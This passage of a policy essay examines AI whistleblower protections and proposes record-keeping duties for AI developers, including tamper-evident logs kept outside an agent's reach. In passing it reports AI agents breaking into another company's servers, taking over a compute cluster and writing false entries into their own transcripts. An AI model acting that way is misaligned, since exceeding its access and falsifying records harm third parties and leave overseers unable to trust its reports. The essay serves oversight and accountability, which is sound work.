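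It is also not known what the three allegedly shared, which policy they broke, or whether OpenAI has dismissed other people for the same conduct. Casar and his colleagues asked about much of this and wanted answers by 13 November. Nolan also cautioned in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that the information might have been unrelated to the incidents OpenAI was slow to disclose.

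The dismissals identify people whom an investigator should question, but they are not evidence that OpenAI hid a dangerous capability. Korbak should know what METR asked to see and what OpenAI refused to show it. A subpoena could require him to answer regardless of whether OpenAI was right to dismiss him, and a private confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from testifying.

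### The companies' case for confidentiality

OpenAI had good reasons to restrict some of this information. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least part of what the company was investigating concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. A plan of a developer's internal systems would help anyone trying to steal a model. OpenAI had also just spent the summer removing its own agents from those systems.

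Removing sensitive details before sending material, as Balesni reportedly did, reduces the danger but leaves one employee to decide what is safe. A researcher who studies monitoring may not recognise a detail that would be useful to a hacker, and customers' private data can appear in unexpected places. The recipient may also have weaker security than the developer.

Confidentiality can help investigators, because people write franker memos when they trust their colleagues not to pass them on. If any doubt about a model might appear in a newspaper, staff will raise their doubts by phone, and investigators will have fewer written records to find.

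These arguments justify controlling where information goes, but not keeping it from a regulator. They are also strongest when staff have an approved way to reach qualified outsiders. Nolan reports that Anthropic promised in September to let evaluators like METR verify its safety practices. Investigators can test a company's good faith by checking whether it punishes leaks evenly. If it ignores employees who pass flattering results to friends at other organisations but dismisses those who pass on worrying ones, security is probably not the real reason for the dismissals.

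### The 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

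Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. The signature proves that he approved the documents but not that he read every clause. Similarly, an executive's sign-off on a long system card would not prove that the executive had read all of it.

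OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

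In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to examine whether OpenAI's agreements had unlawfully discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. An SEC rule prohibits anyone, including private companies, from using a confidentiality agreement to impede communication with the agency. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

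The exit agreements show that OpenAI wanted to prevent criticism. Many companies ask for milder promises of the same kind, so the agreements are weak evidence that OpenAI had anything specific to hide.

### Whom the law protects

After the October dismissals, Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that existing law generally protects California whistleblowers when they tell the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, "not when they disclose information to private third parties or the press". Bullock said that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, but that this did not make the dismissals right. He was withholding judgement until more facts were known.

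The main rules differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

| Rules | Who | Telling whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's AI safety law | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents" | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a similar colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers |
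| General California law | Any employee | Government, law enforcement, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | A violation of any law or regulation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Fraud on shareholders and some other frauds |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who have reported to the SEC before the company retaliates | The SEC | A possible violation of securities law |
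| Federal trade-secret immunity | Any individual, including a contractor | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors and others who learned of the problem through work | The company, an authority or, in limited circumstances, the public | A breach of the AI Act, among other EU laws |

In every row except the last two, the employee needs only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. The EU rules have a similar standard. Trade-secret immunity is narrower because it blocks a lawsuit over the secret but does not stop the company from firing the person who disclosed it.

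EU whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They allow disclosure to the widest range of recipients, including the public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. They would probably do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco who works for an American company.

Bullock's point leaves the three researchers one possible argument. If they had also reported a breach of the law to managers, and the report contributed to their dismissal, California law would require OpenAI to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI would then need to support "breach of trust" with details. But raising a concern about monitoring does not automatically count as reporting a legal violation, and Nolan judged that the three likely would not qualify on the facts known in early October.

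SB 53 also prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that large developers must provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. Employees can ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating, and those who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

### Where the protection runs out

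The gaps are easier to see with a few examples.

A contractor who tests a developer's models might discover that its system card is false. California's SB 53 protects only some of the developer's own employees, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it does not protect evaluation providers. The contractor could give the test results to the Attorney General in confidence without being liable under trade-secret law. But the developer could decline to renew the contract, and California's general whistleblower law might not help because it mainly protects people from their own employer. New York's whistleblower law covers many independent contractors.

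*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection under SB 53. A communications editor who sees a bad test result removed from a draft model card, but has no responsibility for safety risks, would probably not qualify. This gap matters less because California's general whistleblower law should protect any employee who tells the government or a manager about a materially false statement on catastrophic risk, since such a statement violates SB 53, a state statute.

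Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned a state official in June 2026 that the company's agents would break into somebody else's servers. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that legal protection would be unclear. They say SB 53 covers safety disclosures only if the risk meets its definition of catastrophic. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that, as far as anyone knows. However, according to the statutory text on FindLaw, SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's rules. The size of the expected damage would therefore not matter if the engineer reasonably believed that OpenAI was violating its safety framework, but California law might offer no protection if the engineer thought only that the tests were dangerous.

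Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes over these protections into private arbitration.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes that bill, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, attaching the protections to it gave them their best chance of a vote. Neither version had become law by late August.

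The bill would not have settled the October dispute, because it is meant for people who warn the government or their own company, and OpenAI complained about information that allegedly went to a private group. An employee who wants legal protection while helping an outside evaluator would still do better to send the same evidence to a regulator first.

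## Which records AI developers should have to keep

An employee can point investigators to a record only if somebody kept it. In most of the earlier cases, no law required anyone to.

| Case | Record that mattered most | Why it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies in Minnesota | Research memos and minutes | Habit. The companies filed them, and a court later forced them out |
| Brown & Williamson | The papers a paralegal copied | Luck |
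| Purdue's 2007 plea | Purdue's own studies, and its letters to the FDA | Habit |
| Opioid distributors | Shipment data in the ARCOS database | Law |
| Martin Elling of McKinsey | His email about deleting files, and traces on his laptop | Luck. He had tried to destroy the evidence |
| Boeing | Mark Forkner's chat messages | Habit |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's safety framework and system card | Habit, and since January 2026 partly law |
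| The German wiki | The site's edit history and server logs | Luck. They belonged to a stranger |
| The Hugging Face break-in | The agents' transcripts | Habit |

Companies mostly kept these records because they were useful to the business. That is weak protection, because a company can change its habits once it expects lawsuits, as BAT did when it planned a "spring clean" of its research papers. The table also leaves out an unknown number of cases in which the record vanished before anyone looked for it.

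### What developers must keep now

| Rules | What a developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in California | The original of anything it redacts from a required public document | Five years |
| RAISE Act in New York, from January 2027 | The same | Five years |
| EU Code of Practice: tests | Detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards, with results | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
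| EU Code of Practice: incidents | What it learned about each serious incident | At least five years |
| EU Code of Practice: decisions | Key decisions about assessing and reducing risk | No stated period |

American rules require developers to keep few records. In the invented example, the developer's model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks without tools and 58 with them. If the developer had put both results in its system card and blacked out the 58 for security reasons, California's SB 53 would require it to explain the redaction and keep the unredacted original. But if it had never put the 58 in the card, the retention rule would not require it to keep any record of that result. The card might still be illegally misleading, but the rule would not help anyone prove it. The California Legislature also left breaches of the retention duty off its list of violations that carry a fine.

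SB 53 indirectly creates some useful records. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. At least once a quarter, they must also share anonymous staff warnings with their officers and directors, except those a warning accuses. Purdue's quarterly board reports helped Massachusetts argue that the directors knew about suspect doctors, and the reports under SB 53 could similarly help investigators argue that an AI developer's directors knew about dangerous capabilities.

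The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set a much stronger rule. It required a developer to keep its test results for as long as it deployed the model plus five years, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. A first violation carried a penalty of up to $10 million. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the rule on test results and kept only a duty like California's.

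That was a loss for investigators, although the old rule had a loophole. It covered only tests "used in any assessment" that the law or the company's safety plan required, so the hypothetical developer could have argued that it never used the run that scored 58 in such an assessment. New York's financial regulator may be able to restore part of the rule, since it can consider further reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

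European rules go further. The safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign must make their evaluations reproducible, so that other researchers could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company probably could not do that for long without keeping its settings and the model itself.

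Still, although the code requires a "detailed description" of each evaluation, it does not expressly require transcripts or checkpoints. It also lets companies wait until the EU's AI Office asks before they compile their record of key decisions. If they write down their reasons only then, the record will be much less convincing. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code's separate transparency chapter requires companies to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", but deliberate changes are a greater concern when a company may be concealing what it knew.

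Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on what a company knew and when. Under the European code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York will allow 72 hours from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. None of these rules expressly requires the developer to record who first noticed the problem and when, so a regulator may struggle to show that a report was late.

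Records that a law requires a company to create can be powerful evidence. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit by investors in General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to describe the accident to regulators. In March 2025 a judge compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough for the investors to allege both a false statement and a guilty state of mind, which they still had to prove.

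### What the federal bills would add

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They would presumably have to submit test results, which would leave a dated copy outside the company. But the government would have only what the company chose to send. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a test that staff abandoned or a result that never reached a report. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and its value to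 an investigator would depend on what its new regulator demanded.

### Drugs, securities and aircraft

Other industries must keep the kinds of records that AI developers can currently throw away. American laboratories that test the safety of drugs on animals must keep the raw data for at least two years after a study ends, even if they abandoned the study and never sent it to the FDA. Companies must list most human trials beyond the earliest phase in a public register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so there is a public record of a trial even if it goes badly and nobody publishes the result. After a drug goes on sale, its maker must keep reports of side effects for ten years.

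Stockbrokers must keep their business communications for three years, and auditors must keep their working papers for seven. These papers must include documents that contradict the auditors' final conclusions on an important matter. That rule followed the collapse of Enron in 2001, when staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded Enron documents. The same rule would make an AI developer's launch file far more useful to investigators, because the company could not delete memos that raised concerns and keep only the reassuring ones.

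Aircraft makers must keep quality records for five years, or ten for critical components. Kierans and colleagues add that aviation's main software standard requires documentation that can be traced through a program's whole life. But a short retention period can still deprive investigators of evidence. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time, and it recorded over the accident. Congress has since voted to require 25 hours.

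Record-keeping rules in the United States are currently stricter for a broker's emails about a bond trade than for an AI developer's log of a model breaking into a simulated network.

### A minimum set of records

The failures in the earlier cases suggest eight kinds of record that a developer should have to keep about its tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Record | Failure of proof it would address |
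|---|---|
| A register of every evaluation run, including abandoned ones | Minnesota spent sixteen months fighting for an index of tobacco documents |
| Every checkpoint that staff tested for dangerous capabilities or released | OpenAI and its critics still dispute whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously for long periods in February |
| Elicitation settings for each run | Boeing kept citing a 2012 test after it had made MCAS much more powerful |
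| Raw transcripts | The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had none from the days before agents took over an OpenAI cluster |
| The launch memo, with any dissents | Michael Teal approved the MCAS redesign and later said he hadn't known its main dangers |
| An incident log with the time anyone first knew | OpenAI gave no date for when it learned of the German wiki |
| Exchanges with outside testers, including redactions | OpenAI and Tomek Korbak give different accounts of his dealings with METR |
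| Chat and email among staff who test, report or approve the model | Philip Morris deleted the emails of at least eleven managers and officers |

The register of test runs is the most important record because an investigator can use it to find all the others. Software should create an entry before each run begins and add the result afterwards. If staff stop a run halfway because the score looks alarming, the register will still show an entry with no result, which somebody will have to explain.

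The developer should record every setting that could change an evaluation's score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a good starting list from the European code: the computing power a model may use while answering, rate limits, the software around the model, its tools, any extra training and the wording of the prompts. The developer should also record which safeguards were on.

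A launch memo can be short, but it should name the people who approved the release, list the runs they saw, and give the reasons for leaving any run out of the system card. Anyone who disagreed should be able to add a paragraph that their manager can't edit. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend documenting the factual basis for every public claim about AI before making it. A developer could do this by attaching run numbers to the sentences in its draft card. In the invented case, the sentence about 12 solved tasks would cite run 1, and a reviewer would probably ask about run 2.

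Ten years would be a sensible retention period for most of these records. It matches the European rule on evaluations and the longest time the government can have to sue under the False Claims Act. California's five-year retention period could end before that deadline. Five years seems enough for staff chat, because it contains much more private or irrelevant material. That is also the outer limit for most private securities-fraud suits. A legal hold would extend either period.

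### Making the records hard to alter

A log is of little use if the people or models it describes can rewrite it. OpenAI's agents put false entries in some of their own transcripts in 2026, so a developer should no longer let an agent's machine hold the only record of what the agent did.

The recording software should run outside the agent's test environment, where it can copy each command and reply as it passes. It should send the copies immediately to storage that allows new entries but not changes. Cloud providers already sell storage with a lock that even the customer's administrators can't remove before a set date, partly because American brokers need it. The accounts that control this storage should be separate from those that run the tests. Otherwise, an agent that took over the test system might be able to stop the recording, even if it couldn't change existing records.

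A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and in a chain each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. Real systems use complicated formulas, but a toy version could start with the number 123. Each new entry's fingerprint is then calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number in the entry and keeping the last three digits.

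| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: model solves 12 tasks | 7 × 123 + 12 = 873 | 873 |
| 10 March: model solves 58 tasks | 7 × 873 + 58 = 6,169 | 169 |
| 30 March: 6 people attend the launch review | 7 × 169 + 6 = 1,189 | 189 |

If somebody later changes the 58 to 48, the second fingerprint should be 159 and the third 119, which don't match the recorded 169 and 189. Deleting the second entry would also break the chain, because the launch review's fingerprint should then be 117.

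The toy formula is easy to cheat because 1,058 solved tasks would give the same fingerprint as 58. With a modern formula such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry with the same fingerprint as the real one.

However, someone who controls the whole log could change the 58 and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain would still look intact. The developer should therefore send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator, at the end of every day. If the regulator received 189 on 30 March and the developer later produces a chain with 119 for that date, somebody has changed the log. The regulator learns nothing about the tests from the fingerprints, provided the developer adds a long random number to each entry. Without one, anybody could work out a hidden score by trying every number from 0 to 100.

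A hash chain can't show that a test was never recorded. If a researcher ran the second test outside the normal system, the chain would go straight from 3 March to the launch review and every fingerprint would be correct. After the Alaska Airlines accident, Boeing similarly could not find the paperwork for removing and refitting the panel, and told Congress that its staff had probably never created it. A hash chain also can't detect a false score entered on the day of the test.

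The best way to find missing entries in the register is to compare it with a second record kept for another purpose. Big evaluations use a lot of computing power, and companies track who uses it. If the accounts show that the hacking team used 3,000 hours of chip time on 10 March and the register shows no run, an investigator can ask what the team was running. This check could still miss a small test.

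### The incentive not to test

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, makes the most serious objection to relying on records like these in lawsuits. A company that studies its product's risks creates evidence that the product can cause harm. It also creates evidence that it knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. The prospect of being sued therefore gives the company a reason not to study those risks. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying in AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

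Holding companies liable without proof of carelessness would not remove their incentive to avoid keeping damaging records. Plaintiffs would still want evidence that the company knew of the danger, in order to win larger damages. Evidence that the product caused the harm would become even more costly to the company, because it could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

A duty to keep records could make this incentive worse, because the easiest way to avoid having to keep an alarming result is not to run the test. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, citing research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of good governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability. That is plausible for a developer whose records show careful work, but it would do little to reassure one that expects to find something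 terrible.

Lawmakers should combine the duty to keep records with a duty to test. The European code does this by requiring signatories to evaluate their models with up-to-date elicitation methods. The register would also show when a company cut back on testing. If it ran 40 hacking evaluations on its last model and two on the next, it would need a good explanation, and an email about avoiding bad results would be strong evidence of wilful blindness.

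Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer harms someone and neither discovered and disclosed the incident nor took reasonable steps to do so. He also suggests making directors personally liable for some catastrophes if the company had not hired independent investigators. But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that governments or independent experts must be able to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. That seems right, because a plaintiff can claim extra damages only after an injury and a successful lawsuit, while an inspector could read the register without waiting for either.

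More record-keeping may also make companies' public statements vaguer. Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer "plain, nontechnical language that is less likely to be measured" against a legal or industry definition. This is sensible advice to a client, but following it would leave investigators with detailed private records and fewer public statements that those records could disprove. Lawmakers could limit this problem by requiring specific numbers in system cards.

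### Hazards, secrets and cost

Some of these records would be dangerous in the wrong hands, especially transcripts of successful attacks and checkpoints trained not to refuse requests. A company could reduce the risk by encrypting old checkpoints, keeping them offline and requiring several people to unlock them. A regulator could let the company delete the most dangerous checkpoints early, once independent testers had repeated the important runs and kept the scores. Deleting them would destroy some evidence, but that may be better than spending ten years guarding a model that could be used as a weapon.

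Protecting trade secrets is a weaker objection, since a developer can keep records without publishing them. For models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and sharing the details confidentially with regulators or trusted outsiders. They accept that this can't remove a company's fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads, but raising objections is part of a regulator's role.

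A developer could also deposit sealed copies with an independent custodian, who would open them only under a court order or another legal demand. This would prevent the company from tampering with the evidence or deleting it. It would also create a new target for thieves, so the custodian should probably hold the register, launch memos and scores, and leave the checkpoints with the developer. Daily fingerprints would still show whether the developer had altered the checkpoints.

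Storing model checkpoints and transcripts costs relatively little. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, roughly an ordinary cloud price, keeping it costs about $80 a month. Fifty such checkpoints would cost about $480,000 over ten years. Transcripts of a thousand attempts, at 50 million tokens each, would take up roughly 200 gigabytes and cost about $4 a month to store.

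Those figures exclude the cost of security and of the engineers needed to keep old models running on new equipment. The objection is also stronger if developers must keep records of everything their agents do. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data after its incidents, which would cost about $1 million a month to store at the same price. Developers should therefore have to keep full transcripts of dangerous-capability tests and reported incidents, but could delete most other agent logs after about a year.

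### Talk that moves off the record

If a company keeps every message, some people will phone each other instead, as Massachusetts suspected Richard Sackler of doing.

Brokers must keep their business messages, but many employees discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones instead. Since December 2021 the SEC has charged more than 100 firms for failing to keep these messages and collected more than $2 billion in penalties. The fines show that a regulator can punish the practice when it finds it, but also that the practice became common despite a clear, decades-old rule.

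Developers should have to record in writing why they stopped a run, changed a scoring rule, left a result out of the model card or approved a launch. Staff could still discuss these decisions privately, since a ban on private conversation would be unworkable and would probably make them less frank. But someone would have to sign the reason afterwards, so investigators could trace a false reason to the person who signed it.

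### When a record is missing

When a party loses evidence, a court can draw an adverse inference, assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. For lost electronic records, the federal rule requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when a company says an automatic schedule deleted the logs.

A legislature could set an easier standard for records that the law specifically requires. Employment law provides a precedent. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), an employer had not kept the legally required records of its workers' hours. The Supreme Court held that the workers could prove their hours by reasonable inference and that the employer then had to rebut their evidence, because otherwise the employer would have benefited from its own failure to keep records.

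Suppose computing accounts show that a developer ran a hacking test on 10 March, but the result is gone. A court could presume that the model had crossed the company's threshold unless the company showed otherwise. A developer that had lost the result by accident could respond by rerunning the test on the preserved checkpoint. The presumption should cover only the model's capabilities, because a missing result does not justify assuming that a particular executive knew and lied. Prosecutors could not rely on the presumption in a criminal trial.

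The remedy is also useless unless someone can show that the record should have existed, which is another reason to keep the register separate from the results.

Penalties for missing records would work better alongside some protection for companies that come forward. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA. If they do so within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that involved no crime or accident. A similar rule could bar plaintiffs from using a developer's prompt report of a dangerous test result to win punitive damages. This would reduce the legal risk of looking for bad news, the problem Ramakrishnan identified.

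The protection should cover only the report itself, not the underlying logs. Otherwise, companies would report everything to make their files unusable in court. The protection should also end if the company hid the same result from the public or did nothing about the danger.
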